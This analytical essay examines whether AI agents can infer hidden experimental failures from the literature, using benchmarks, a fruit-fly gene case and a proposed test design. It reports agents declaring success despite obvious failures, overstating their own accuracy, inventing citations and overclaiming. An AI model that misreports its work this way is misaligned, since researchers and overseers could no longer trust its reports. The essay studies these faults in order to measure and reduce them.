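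The top score is very weak evidence of performance in biology. Claude Opus 5.5 earned it after completing only 44 of the 100 tasks, because its provider's filter for biological risk blocked the rest. Only four of the 44 were biology tasks, and it averaged 0.185 on those. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its medium setting, completed all 100 tasks and averaged 0.431 overall and 0.384 on the 20 biology tasks. Tu and colleagues used pilot runs of GPT-6 Astra to judge how difficult each task was, so its average partly reflects which tasks they kept. They compared the agents with random rankings rather than human experts, so the scores don't show whether a biologist would do better.

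The private tasks are the cleanest evidence that the agents can predict results, because no model could have seen the answers. Twelve of the 13 combinations did significantly better than random rankings. Accuracy depended heavily on what the experiment measured, so an agent's success with one measurement is a poor reason to trust it with another, even on similar materials. All 13 scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when they ranked battery liquids by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when they ranked the same kind of liquids by the range of voltages they can withstand.

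More computing time made no detectable difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra typically took almost five times as long at its highest setting as at its medium one, and scored no better. Choosing the right thing to calculate mattered more. In one task, agents ranked eight molecules by how efficiently they give off light after absorbing it. Five runs that compared the ways the molecules lose energy scored between 0.55 and 0.88, while four that looked mainly at how strongly the molecules emit light scored between −0.50 and 0.17. All nine runs spent hours on detailed calculations.

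The agents also overestimated their own accuracy. In 63 reports that stated an expected correlation, the median expectation was 0.61 and the median actual correlation was 0.49. The expectations were almost unrelated to how well each run did. When the agents revised a complete ranking, they made it worse about as often as they improved it.

Asking several agents would help less than one might expect, because their rankings agreed with one another much more closely (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). One reason is that the agents tended to rank results as if they rose or fell steadily with temperature, concentration or a similar condition. A quarter of their rankings followed such a condition almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured ones. If five agents all infer that an approach failed, they may be relying on the same assumption, so their agreement should not count as five independent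 pieces of evidence.

### What the forecasts could draw on

The agents and models in the two laboratory benchmarks judged plausibility from the experimental set-up and what they knew or could find about the science. The teams in the Challenge also had the original paper's statistics. Only Danchev and colleagues systematically used the later record, by counting who had confirmed or contradicted each claim. None of these tests measured whether a machine could draw conclusions from a changed protocol, a fall in citations or an abandoned line of research.

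Judging plausibility is most useful for finding ideas that are wrong, and much less useful for finding technical failures, in which a good idea never gets a proper test. The laboratory benchmarks contain few technical failures because every question needs a measured answer. Tu and colleagues chose public studies with complete measurements, gave priority to groups with a good record in the relevant methods, and avoided comparisons whose results were too close to separate from experimental error. These rules are sensible for a fair test of prediction, but they exclude many of the experiments that a search for unreported failures is meant to find.

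A ranking also doesn't show which results count as failures. An agent might correctly predict that one additive gives a lower yield than another, even though both yields are high enough to be useful. To flag a failure, it would need to predict that a result was too poor to continue with, which depends on what the laboratory was trying to achieve.

Forecasts could still give an agent a better starting point than one base rate for a whole field. In the earlier invented example, 30% of approaches fail. If a forecast puts one approach in the bottom fifth, and the third round's likelihood ratio of 2.1 applies, that approach's chance of failure rises to 47%. A missing follow-up, with a likelihood ratio of 2, would then raise it to 64%.

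That calculation assumes the two signs are independent, but they probably aren't. Other scientists can also see that a claim looks implausible or has weak statistics, and may decide not to build on it even if it is right. If the missing follow-up had a ratio of only 1.5 among claims with low forecasts, the chance of failure would be 57%. The true figure is unknown, and measuring it would require a set of approaches with known outcomes, a forecast for each, and a record of which had a follow-up.

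## How would an AI agent infer a hidden failure, and where would it go wrong?

A forecast can identify a doubtful claim, but to infer a hidden failure an agent also has to work out what happened after the claim was published. One of the fruit-fly claims in the ReproSci project can serve as an example. *Undertaker Drosophila junctophilin links Draper mediated phagocytosis and calcium* (Cuttell, 2008) reported that flies need a gene called *undertaker* for phagocytosis, the process by which cells engulf dead cells and microbes. The project later tested the claim. Because the example was chosen with the result already known, it can illustrate the steps but can't show how often they work.

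### Building the record

The agent first has to find every name for what it is looking for. The 2008 abstract calls the gene Undertaker or UTA. FlyBase's *Dmel\rtp* (2026), an entry in the main database of fly genes, lists it as retinophilin, with *rtp*, CG10233, 9C4 and *undertaker* among its other names. Mecklenburg, Takemori and colleagues (2010) studied the same gene in the eye in *Retinophilin is a light-regulated phosphoprotein required to suppress photoreceptor dark noise*, but their abstract uses only the names retinophilin, RTP and CG10233. An agent that searched abstracts for "undertaker" would miss the later paper and might conclude that nobody had worked on the gene since 2008.

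The agent also has to decide which claim it is checking. The 2008 paper made a claim about this gene and a wider claim that engulfment depends on calcium. Later studies supported the wider claim. An agent that counted them as follow-ups to the gene claim would wrongly class the gene claim as confirmed.

Next, the agent builds a dated list of papers, theses, conference abstracts, grants and patents. Theses and abstracts sometimes describe attempts that were never published as papers. Grants show what a laboratory planned to do, and patents can show that work continued in private. The agent uses the dates to exclude later discoveries from the inference. FlyBase's entry comes from a June 2026 release, so the agent would have to trace each comment to its source and discard anything newer than the test.

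The agent then estimates how much follow-up to expect if the claim were true. If the gene mattered for engulfment, the original laboratory would probably have published more about it, and other groups would have included its mutants in their studies. Nearly three-quarters of the claims in this field had some follow-up, so the lack of any here is informative.

The silence could have other explanations, such as researchers lacking a good mutant or losing interest in the question. The 2010 paper makes the first explanation less likely, because Mecklenburg and colleagues had flies with the gene deleted. But they were studying vision and had little reason to test engulfment, so the mutant's existence doesn't show that anyone used it for that.

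A better way to tell the explanations apart is to check where the gene is active. According to a comment in FlyBase, the gene's RNA is present in the head but undetectable in the early embryo. The claim concerned macrophages (cells that engulf debris) in embryos, and a gene usually has to make RNA in a cell to have an effect there. The FlyBase comment therefore counts against the claim, whether or not anyone followed the claim up. It isn't conclusive, because it covers only the early embryo, and a few macrophages might contain too little RNA to detect.

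### From the record to a probability

In the earlier invented example, the base rate of failure was 30%, and a missing follow-up with a likelihood ratio of 2 raised it to 46%. Suppose a mismatch between where a gene is active and where it supposedly works is three times as common for wrong claims as for right ones. The chance that this claim is wrong would then be 72%, compared with 63% if the ratio were 2 and 81% if it were 5. Nobody has measured that ratio, so the agent should report the range and the assumptions behind it.

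These figures give the chance that the claim is wrong, which is different from the chance that somebody tested it, failed to confirm it and didn't report the result. If laboratories had done this for half of all wrong claims like this one (another invented figure), the chance of a hidden failure would be only about 36%.

When the ReproSci project tested flies that lacked the gene, their immune cells engulfed dead cells and bacteria normally. This is strong but not decisive evidence against the original claim, because the project used cells from larvae and the claim concerned embryos. The result also doesn't show whether another laboratory had already tried and failed to reproduce the finding.

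### What an agent adds to an expert

Vision researchers might never have heard of *undertaker*, and experts on engulfment might never read a paper about vision. An agent can search for every name in every database, read theses in several languages, and do the same for hundreds of other claims.

An AI agent can read far more papers than a person can, but it lacks the informal knowledge from conferences and laboratories that helped the fly experts choose which claims to test. Westlake and colleagues write on the ReproSci website that experts generally know which claims are wrong, while newcomers may waste time building on them. An agent could make the same mistake as a newcomer. To reduce that risk, it could draft questions for the original researchers, since the economists' project described earlier got some of its missing results by asking.

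### Mistaking a poor search for silence

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether AI agents can infer unreported failures from the literature. The best evidence comes from related tasks, many of them outside biology.

Agents that review literature can mistake a gap in their own search for a gap in the research. *PARIS* (Cruz et al., 2026) describes a team of agents that carries out systematic reviews. In one review, no included paper dealt with removing duplicate records, although researchers had published tools for this. Cruz et al. attributed the gap to the agents' search terms. They could recognise the mistake because they knew of work that the search should have found. An agent looking for follow-ups to an obscure technique may not know of any such work, so it should first check that its search finds known follow-ups to similar techniques.

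The agents also skipped or improvised some rules that existed only as written instructions. In one run, they counted either 13 or 19 studies that predated large language models, because they defined the same quantity in different ways. An error of that size could easily make an ordinary number of follow-ups look suspiciously low. Having the agent use a program to count from a fixed list would be safer.

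Missing full texts also weaken the inference. If half of all follow-ups are recognisable from their abstracts, and the agent can open the full text of 60% of the others, it would find 80% of all follow-ups. In the earlier example, this would reduce the likelihood ratio of silence from 2 to 1.6, and the estimated chance of failure from 46% to 41%.

Even with the full text, a model may not notice what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tested whether language models could identify information removed from a document. They did poorly, and did worse when less was missing, but improved substantially when a placeholder marked each gap. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better. As a precaution, an agent can similarly mark gaps by listing the records it would expect after a success, such as a second paper, a thesis or a renewed grant, and writing "none found" beside each missing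 one.

An agent can also find a detail without realising that it matters. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) had agents reproduce 13 astronomy papers, 11 of which left some part of the method or its interpretation ambiguous. The agents could retrieve explicit information and carry out well-defined calculations, but they did not reliably recognise when details scattered through a paper affected a later analysis. In a closer study of one paper, 12 workable ways of doing the analysis gave answers from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a unit of astronomical distance), and only one recovered the published value of about 2.70. An agent could similarly copy the note about RNA in the *undertaker* entry into a table and miss that it contradicts the claim.

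### A search that favours success

Searches can also return too many positive papers. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) argues that a question built around a hypothesis will usually match abstracts supporting that hypothesis better than records of null results, which may use different language. Scientists also tend to leave negative findings out of titles and abstracts, the parts of a paper that many searches cover.

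Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the psychological theory that self-control runs down with use. A large replication in 2016 found little support for it. An AI system that retrieved only the earlier papers could still propose new treatments based on the theory and support them with real references.

The *undertaker* case has a similar problem. A search for the gene's role in engulfment would match the 2008 abstract very well and the eye paper badly. The agent could reduce the bias by also searching for each of the gene's names alone. It is unclear how much this would help, because Chauhan's argument for retrieval bias is based on how search systems work and on studies of publication, not on tests of agents.

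### Retracted papers and invented references

A retracted paper can look like a successful follow-up if the agent doesn't know about the retraction. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three offline models about 161 high-profile retracted articles. Given titles and abstracts, the models wrongly said that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, the reasons they gave were often wrong, even when detailed.

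The best model wrongly flagged only 28 of 34,070 sound articles when judging from titles and abstracts, but retractions are also rare. If journals have retracted about 0.12% of papers, as the figures from Lou and colleagues imply, the model would correctly flag about 21 papers in every 100,000 and wrongly flag about 82. Only about one in five of its warnings would be right, and probably fewer for obscure papers. An agent therefore needs to look up each paper's status instead of relying on the model's memory.

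An AI tool with web access may still not check whether a paper has been retracted. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine freely available tools on literature searches and found that none consistently identified or excluded retracted articles. ChatGPT-5 did best, with 8 of 15 correct, while three tools made for research (SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus) had no fully correct results. With only 15 cases, ChatGPT-5's true rate could plausibly be from 30% to 75%.

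An AI model may cite few retracted papers because it fails to find them, rather than out of caution. *AI misuse of retracted literature* put 93 questions based on retracted stem-cell papers to three models. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 on them, and DeepSeek only one. ChatGPT was also the best at identifying which article a question came from. Failure to find the retracted papers may partly explain DeepSeek's low count.

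Chauhan proposes scoring a system as 1 minus the share of its supporting citations that are to retracted papers and carry no warning. Because retractions are rare, Chauhan expects that a system citing broadly would often score about 0.998 without checking anything. The score would be more useful on disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

Invented references may be worse, because one nonexistent follow-up study can make a failed approach look successful. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) audited eight models on 100 research tasks and recorded 312 cases of invented methods or citations. If each model attempted each task once, that is 39% of runs. The counts ranged from 14 to 66 per model. They include invented methods, so invented references alone may be less common.

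The model with only 14 such cases also had 86 cases of overclaiming, one of the highest counts. Checking that every reference exists would therefore miss much of the problem, so the agent also has to open each paper and confirm that it supports the sentence that cites it.

### A tidy story for a gap

After gathering evidence, the agent still has to explain why nothing was reported, and a language model can write a convincing explanation for almost any gap. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have a team of agents produce machine-learning papers. Three failed, and one recurring problem was that agents declared success despite obvious failures. An agent could make the opposite error, inferring a failure that never happened, when a user asks why a laboratory abandoned a technique, because the question already assumes that something went wrong.

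In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) showed how much an agent's instructions can affect its conclusions. They gave two agents the same American health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both had to use defensible methods, and each reached the conclusion it had been asked for.

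The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every 10 units of vitamin D, or 0.0045 points lower per unit. The second found a change of +0.0005 points per unit, with a 95% interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate. The agents reached conflicting conclusions, even though both results were compatible with a very small association. Similarly, two agents could agree about the gaps in a laboratory's record but write opposite accounts of what happened.

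Fa and Culjak recommend that an agent try to refute its own conclusion before reporting it. For a suspected failure, it could give a second agent the same record and ask it to argue that the approach worked. If that argument is about as convincing as the case for failure, the estimated probability of failure should stay close to the base rate.

A system called POPPER designs a series of tests that could disprove a hypothesis and controls how often it wrongly accepts one. It performed about as well as doctoral-level bioinformaticians and took much less time. But POPPER works only with existing databases, so an agent that uses such a system could reject explanations that conflict with the record but couldn't test flies that lack the gene *undertaker*, as the ReproSci project did.

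### Does AI amplify publication bias?

Chauhan makes the broader argument that AI science systems turn publication bias from a slow problem into a fast one. They retrieve mostly positive papers, summarise them confidently, and then use automated reviewers that may reward confident writing. Chauhan measures the starting bias with what he calls the null result gap:

null result gap = share of published hypotheses presented as successful − share of published hypotheses that are true

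In psychology, if papers present 92% of hypotheses as successful and 36% replicate, the gap between the two is 0.56. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology. Lemaitre and colleagues estimated that about 14% of claims in fly immunity are wrong, so the gap there would be about 0.14 if the papers presented every claim as successful.

Despite its name, the gap measures how far published claims overstate the truth, not how many null results are missing. If laboratories run 100 experiments and publish only the 40 successes, all of them correct, the gap is zero even though there are 60 silent failures.

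Chauhan then multiplies three assumed factors, 1.4 for retrieval, 1.3 for writing and 1.2 for evaluation, to get an "amplification index" of 2.18, the factor by which the bias grows. Elsewhere in the paper, the same index also includes the gap itself, which gives 1.22 for psychology. This would be the size of the gap after amplification.

A gap of 1.22 is impossible, because a difference between two shares can't exceed 1. Chauhan replies that the index isn't a probability and that a high value means the system has little remaining pressure to represent failures. But even if a system presented every hypothesis as successful, the psychology gap would rise only from 0.56 to 0.64, or 1.14 times, unless the system also selected claims more likely to be false. Chauhan's most cautious factors, 1.1 at each stage, multiply to 1.33, which is larger than 1.14.

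Applying the factors to odds avoids this problem. The odds that a psychology paper presents a hypothesis as successful are 92 to 8, or 11.5. Multiplying by 2.18 gives odds of 25, or a share of 96%, and a gap of 0.60, so the amplification is modest on these assumptions.

Retrieval that favors positive papers could still make an agent miss failures, because negative papers are already scarce. If retrieval alone multiplied the odds that a paper is positive by 1.4, the share of negative papers would fall from 8% to just under 6%, and the chance of finding at least one among 20 papers would drop from 81% to 70%.

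The evidence for the three factors is also indirect. Chauhan bases the retrieval factor partly on the survey experiments described earlier, in which researchers published strong results more often than null ones. That selection happens before any AI system searches the literature, so it is part of the starting bias. For the evaluation factor, Chauhan cites AI judges' tendency to prefer longer answers or whichever answer comes first, which doesn't show that they prefer positive findings. The writing factor has better support, from a study in which AI summaries overgeneralised scientific claims in 26% to 73% of cases.

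Chauhan acknowledges that the factors are rough estimates and suggests that the true amplification may be larger, because the biases probably reinforce one another. But the biases could also overlap, since the model that writes the summary can't omit negative papers that the search has already left out.

### Finding failures that somebody wrote down

Lee is more optimistic about how language models could use failures. In the past, finding a record of someone else's failed experiment could take more work than repeating it, so journals had some reason to leave failures out. A model can now search and compare records from many laboratories with little effort. Lee also cites work in which adding failed chemical reactions to a language model's training data improved its predictions.

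*Large Knowledge Model* (2026) suggests that better organisation helps. It extracts about 1.4 billion claims from the literature and links them to their sources and to related questions. Agents that used it found nearly twice as much of the known evidence for scientific claims. This would be useful in cases like *undertaker*, where the evidence was public but spread across a gene database and a paper about eyes. But the result doesn't show that agents can infer what nobody recorded.

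Both proposals therefore depend on laboratories recording more of their failures. Lee admits that researchers would need a reason to do the extra work, and that the system wouldn't help if nobody used it. *Large Knowledge Model* describes a future in which agents add their own failures and conclusions to the shared record.

If agents also added inferred failures, they would have to label them clearly. Chauhan warns of "replication laundering", in which one AI system cites another's claim and the claim later reappears as if someone had confirmed it. An agent's 36% guess that somebody had failed to confirm the *undertaker* claim could likewise be recorded as an actual failed experiment, even if nobody had done one.

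## How can these inferences be tested against known outcomes?

Nobody can look up whether an agent's 36% guess about *undertaker* is right, because a silent failure has no published record. Testing such guesses requires ground truth, meaning outcomes known independently of the signs the agent used. Several kinds of record contain such outcomes, but most were created for other purposes.

### Where known outcomes could come from

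| Source | What it records | Who can see it | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| New experiments on unchallenged claims | Whether a claim holds up | The testers, until they publish | Testers prefer claims that are suspicious or easy to test |
| Trial registries | That a trial stopped, and the sponsor's short reason | Anyone | Neutral reasons can hide doubts about the treatment |
| Animal-study approvals | What a laboratory planned to do | Ethics committees and researchers with permission | A plan doesn't show how the work turned out |
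| Structural-genomics records | How far the work on each protein got | Anyone | Work dropped for other reasons can look like failure |
| Company archives | Results of routine tests, good and bad | Staff and chosen partners | They cover only what the company cares about |
| Electronic notebooks | Daily attempts, sometimes with the reason for stopping | The laboratory | Careful record-keepers are more likely to share them |
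| Automated laboratories | Every run and its exact conditions | The operator | They cover only work that machines can do |
| Simulated worlds | The whole truth | The designers | The truth depends on the designers' assumptions |

New experiments can produce answers that aren't in any model's training data, but they are slow. EPFL reports that the ReproSci project took six years, though much of that time went into reviewing 400 papers. The project tested 11 minor claims in addition to the 45 major ones described earlier. An experiment also can't show whether another laboratory had already tried to confirm the claim and not reported the result.

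The cancer replication project mentioned earlier published detailed plans to replicate work from 29 papers and completed the work for 18. *Experiments from unfinished Registered Reports in the Reproducibility Project* is a rare public account of what happened to the other 11. For four papers, the teams began work but stopped without any results. Two more ended with incomplete results because of unexpected difficulties, and for the last five the teams finished only some of the experiments. Without this account, an outsider would have seen 11 plans with no reported results, which is the kind of gap an agent has to interpret. These cases would be good practice material, but they are too few for a test and the answers are online.

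A much larger record comes from the Protein Structure Initiative, an American programme that worked out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins between 2000 and 2015. Its database, TargetTrack, lists more than 350,000 proteins that 35 centres had said they would study. Every week or quarter, the centres reported their progress on each protein, the protocols they had used and any deviations. The database closed in July 2017, and anyone can download the final files. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) explains that the NIH required the programme to make all its data available. The centres also needed complete records because their success rates were low and they wanted to know why.

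### What "work stopped" means

In TargetTrack, the base rate of failure depends heavily on the goal. To determine a protein's structure, a centre usually had to copy the gene, produce the protein, purify it and grow crystals. *PredPPCrys* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2014) cites figures from a related database showing that, by January 2012, laboratories had produced 71.5% of the proteins whose genes they had copied but had grown good crystals of only 4%. The failure rate was therefore about 29% for producing the protein and 96% for crystallising it.

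Tankhilevich, Martinez Cuesta and colleagues (2026) warn in *RP3Net* that a protein that could not be produced may look the same in TargetTrack as one that a centre dropped for another reason, such as because another version of the protein was working well.

People who train prediction software on these records have labelled such cases in different ways. Wang and colleagues labelled each protein by the furthest stage it had reached when work stopped, which gave 23,348 failures and 5,383 successes. *fDETECT webserver* used the recorded reasons for stopping, and counted a protein as a success if the centre had stopped because it found a duplicate in a database. The two datasets could therefore give opposite labels to a protein that a centre purified and then dropped because somebody else had solved its structure. A test of silent failures would need a separate label for work that stopped although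 nothing had gone wrong.

Labels can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues tried an older program on newer records and found that it predicted crystallisation failures slightly worse than guessing. They think this is partly because laboratory methods had improved, making it possible to crystallise proteins that nobody could before. A label should therefore specify that an approach failed with the methods of a particular year.

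The biggest drawback of TargetTrack is that many of its failures probably never led to a paper. A centre that gave up before making any protein had little reason to write one, so an agent would find no protocol to compare and no citations to count. The database is better for testing whether a machine can predict failure than for testing whether it can infer failure from the literature.

### Private records and invented worlds

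Company archives have similar strengths. Tankhilevich and colleagues combined AstraZeneca's internal records of protein production with those of a public–private consortium, giving 67,055 protein versions with known outcomes. They tested their model on 97 new versions of 46 human proteins. They excluded any protein whose structure, or a close relative's, was already in the public database, so the model couldn't do well just by matching proteins to known successes. It was right 77% of the time, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. An agent that infers unreported failures needs the same kind of test, using outcomes that did not exist when its developers trained it.

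Electronic notebooks are probably the best records for testing these inferences, since they can show both that an experiment failed and why the laboratory moved on. But they are private, and some entries will make sense only to the person who wrote them. Automated laboratories can log every failed run, but their records contain few of the human reasons for not reporting failures, such as losing a grant or worrying about reputation.

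In a simulated world, the designers know every answer. *DrugTargetWorld* (Margolis, Schmiedmayer and colleagues, 2026) used invented genetic, protein and health data for 54,000 people at a time. In each world, a hidden model determined which proteins caused a heart disease (between zero and six of them) and which only appeared to. The proteins had anonymous labels, so an agent couldn't rely on what it had read about real proteins.

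Nine agents each attempted 20 worlds with three budgets for virtual experiments, making 540 attempts. The best agent, Claude Opus 5, averaged 39.98 points out of 100. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol found 64% of the true causes on average, but no agent could reliably tell when a protein only looked like a cause. An agent that reads a laboratory's record faces a similar problem when a gap in the record looks like a failure but has an innocent explanation.

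DrugTargetWorld contains no papers or laboratories, so it can't test inference from the literature. Somebody could build a simulation in which invented laboratories run experiments, publish some of them, and lose staff and money. This would show which reasons for an approach disappearing from the literature confuse an agent most. But if the designers decided that 40% of working approaches disappear, an agent that learned this figure would have learned nothing about real biology.

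### A test on harmless biology

The best test would probably compare the inferences with results recorded in laboratory notebooks, and check some of those results with new experiments. It could cover basic research on how fruit flies, yeast and garden plants grow, and exclude research on infection, toxins and anything else with an obvious harmful use.

The organisers would first list approaches that laboratories had published and then not returned to for five years. They would draw 600 at random and ask the laboratories to open their records on those, because laboratories that picked their own cases would probably offer their best stories. Some laboratories will refuse, perhaps because the records are embarrassing, so the organisers should also get the agent's forecasts for those laboratories' approaches. If the agent gives these a much higher probability of failure than the approaches with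 open records, the remaining sample may contain too few failures.

Two people who can't see the agent's answers would then read each record and interview whoever did the work. They would sort the approaches into sound null results, technical failures, published claims that later proved false, approaches that worked but stopped anyway, and unclear cases. Failures already published would not count.

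Suppose 150 of the 600 failed and 450 worked. This 25% failure rate is roughly what the stopped clinical trials suggest after excluding those that couldn't find enough patients. The organisers would match each failure with a working approach of the same age, in the same field and with a similar number of citations when the work stopped. Within these pairs, an agent couldn't score well just by assuming that old or obscure approaches fail more often. The organisers should not match on later citations, because that would remove one of the signs they want to test.

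The agent would see only papers, grants and journal notices dated up to the end of the five-year gap. For each approach, it would give a probability of failure, a probable cause and the passages it relied on. The organisers would decide beforehand what probability counts as a flag.

Half of the matched approaches are failures, so precision among the pairs would be too high. The precision at the real base rate is

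precision = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the share of working approaches that the agent wrongly flags. If the agent flags 40% of failures and 6% of successes, its precision is 87% in the matched pairs, 69% at a base rate of 25% and only 26% at a base rate of 5%. The main result should therefore come from all 600 approaches, which are a random sample, while the pairs show whether the agent uses anything beyond age, field and citations.

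The Brier score needs a similar adjustment. Always answering 25%, the base rate, would score 0.1875, so an agent that scored 0.22 would do worse than that, even though it would beat the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The organisers should also check calibration by grouping the forecasts by predicted probability and counting how many approaches in each group had failed.

To find out which signs matter, the organisers would run the agent again without the laboratory's later methods sections, then without citation data, and so on for each sign. They should also try removing an equal amount of irrelevant text, in case shortening the record alone changes the answers. Removing citation data might make no difference, because the absence of follow-up papers provides much of the same information. Giving the agent only one sign at a time would help to show this overlap.

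The organisers should compare the agent's results with those of experts and of a simple rule that uses only the number of papers published on each approach per year. The experts should judge the same approaches from the same documents and report whether they had heard anything about them informally, so that the organisers can analyse those cases separately. If the rule does as well as the agent, reading the methods sections has not improved the agent's inferences.

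### How many cases are enough?

The number of flagged cases needed to estimate precision is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected precision, d is the acceptable error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. For a precision of 70%, give or take 10 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.01, or about 81 cases.

That is more than the 45 major claims ReproSci tested, and more than all 56 including the minor ones. With 45 flagged cases, the error would be about 13 points. The project's claims weren't sampled from one agent's flags, so an agent would probably flag only some of them, making the error larger.

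In the test described above, the agent would flag 60 failures and 27 working approaches. These 87 flags are just enough to estimate its precision, and the 150 failures would give its sensitivity to within about eight percentage points. Reducing the error in precision to five points would take 323 flags, and therefore more than 2,200 approaches, which is probably too many notebooks to read.

It is harder to show that the agent is better than the simple rule. If the agent's precision were 70% and the rule's were 60%, a test would need about 350 flags from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming they flagged different approaches. Comparing Brier scores would be more efficient because both methods give a forecast for all 600 approaches.

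### When the agent has already seen the answers

Leakage occurs when information about the answers reaches the agent before the test. *Reproducibility study finds Drosophila immune research studies do well in retesting* (2025), a July notice for fly researchers, links to the ReproSci preprints and to a news story about them in *Nature*. A model trained on text from after that date may have had the outcomes in its training data. If it concludes that the *undertaker* claim is wrong, that conclusion may come from the published result rather than from inference.

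An earlier cut-off isn't completely safe. Westlake and colleagues write on the project's website that they had already tested about 12 claims and included the unpublished results in their comments there. The site opened in July 2023, so some outcomes may have been online well before the preprints.

The ReproSci tests would be a poor benchmark even without leakage, because an agent that labelled all 45 major claims as wrong would have 84% precision.

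Researchers can check for leakage by asking the model for its verdicts without giving it any documents. If the verdicts are almost as accurate as those it gives with the documents, they probably come from memory or general knowledge of the subject. Anonymous labels work in a simulated world but are less useful with real papers, because a model may recognise a study from its experiments. Unpublished notebooks are safer, as were the unpublished experiments in *Science Prediction Universe*.

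Databases can also leak information from the future. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) examined updates to PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers. The updates contained about 2.5 million record versions, of which 1.3 million replaced existing records. One subject heading that PubMed introduced in 2019 now appears on articles from 2006. An agent that searched today's PubMed for papers published before 2010 could therefore see labels that did not exist yet. The organisers need a copy of the database saved at the time, or at least a way to remove later additions.

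Developers can also use later data by mistake when they tune a system. Gracia was building a program to detect growing research topics and checked a revised version using data up to 2025. The program's assessments of topics from 2021 therefore drew on data showing the later decline in COVID-19 research. Without the later data, the revised version did far worse than the previous one.

### Sealing the predictions

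Gracia's protocol is meant to stop developers from adjusting their predictions, or the rules for judging them, once the outcomes are known. It fixes four things in advance. For silent failures, these would be the date of the saved literature, the list of 600 approaches, the definition of failure used to judge each one, and a comparison with flagging approaches from that list at random.

The developer then computes a fingerprint of the prediction file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and records the fingerprint with a timestamp in the Bitcoin blockchain. In Gracia's newest lists, each prediction also has its own fingerprint, so the developer can reveal one prediction without the others. Random characters added to each prediction before fingerprinting stop outsiders from identifying it by computing fingerprints for every likely answer.

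A seal proves when somebody made a prediction, but a team could seal 20 different lists and reveal only the best. Teams therefore need to announce every list they seal, as Gracia does, including those they later withdraw. Sealing predictions early is also better. Gracia sealed five of six lists more than a year after the date of the information they used, and none of the six will have a verdict before 2029.

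The results so far come from past years whose outcomes Gracia already knew. Of 120 places on the program's lists, 85 went to topics whose yearly publications at least tripled within three years and reached 100. That is 47 times the number expected from random choices among all topics, but only 3.2 times that expected from random choices among the program's own candidates. The second comparison is fairer because the candidates were already much more likely than other topics to grow. Gracia has a financial interest in the company that sells the lists and has not published how the program works, so the sealed predictions will be much better evidence.

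The signals that failed are more useful for a test of silent failures. Gracia tried several that seemed promising, including changes in research teams, the spread of papers across journals and the movement of a topic out of its country of origin. Many simply reflected publication volume, and their advantage disappeared once the analysis accounted for the number of papers. Some signals changed direction when Gracia compared topics within groups.

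The same thing could easily happen with changed protocols. A laboratory with 20 papers on a technique has more opportunities to change its protocol than one with four, and more opportunities to publish a correction. An agent that counted protocol changes could be measuring little more than how much the laboratory had published. The test therefore needs the rule based on publication counts, and ideally pairs matched on the number of papers.

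Gracia also tested whether the strength of early interest in a drug predicted its success. Among 125 molecules, 16 of which later failed, the signal ranked a surviving molecule above a failed one 49.6% of the time, no better than chance, with an interval from 35% to 65%. Sixteen failures are too few to rule out a modest effect, but the result is a reason not to treat a surge of papers as evidence that an approach works.

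### When people dispute the answer

The test of a sealed prediction is only as reliable as the label used to judge it. *A retrospective analysis of 400 publications reveals patterns of irreplicability* reports that three ReproSci verdicts changed after feedback from other scientists: one from verified to challenged, one from challenged to unchallenged and one from unchallenged to verified. Westlake and colleagues themselves think it likely that some of the verified claims are wrong.

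Some labels also cover more than one situation. The project's "partially verified" category includes correct claims whose original data were not supported by later work, and sound data that the original team misinterpreted. An agent that reported a failed experiment could be right in the first case and wrong in the second.

A label may rest on the same evidence as the inference it is used to test. A reviewer of *Reproducibility of Scientific Claims in Drosophila Immunity* objected that the project sometimes disputed a claim because the gene seemed inactive at the right time, even though a few cells might make enough of the protein. An agent could use the same record of gene activity to doubt the *undertaker* claim. If the label also relied on that record, their agreement would be only weak evidence that the inference was correct. Labels should come from experiments or laboratory notes that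 the agent hasn't seen.

The organisers also have to choose a definition of failure before they see any predictions. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* used seven methods to compare 158 effects with the original results, because no single method is generally accepted. The organisers should choose one main definition and report how much the scores change under others.

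Random mistakes in the labels would usually make a good agent look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels were wrong in each direction, a true precision of 70% would appear to be 66%. If two people labelled every case independently, the organisers could measure how often they disagreed and report scores separately for the cases where they agreed.

### Right about the failure, wrong about the cause

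The ReproSci project tested a claim that flies need a gene called *psidin* to switch on a particular immune gene. Flies with two independent mutations in *psidin* switched it on normally. According to the project, the flies in the original study probably had small differences in the DNA of the immune gene itself, which stopped the laboratory's test from detecting its activity.

An agent might notice that later papers used different flies and infer that the claim was wrong because another mutation had weakened the immune response. The agent would be right that the claim was wrong, but a laboratory that believed its explanation might look for a mutation that doesn't exist and keep using the faulty test.

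The cause therefore needs its own score. If the agent names the right cause for 36 of the 60 failures it catches, its accuracy on cause is 60%, but only 41% of its 87 flags are correct about both the failure and the cause. The organisers should compare the agent's 36 correct answers with the number it would get by always naming the most common cause, which requires no evidence from the papers. If half of the 60 were technical failures, that number would be 30.

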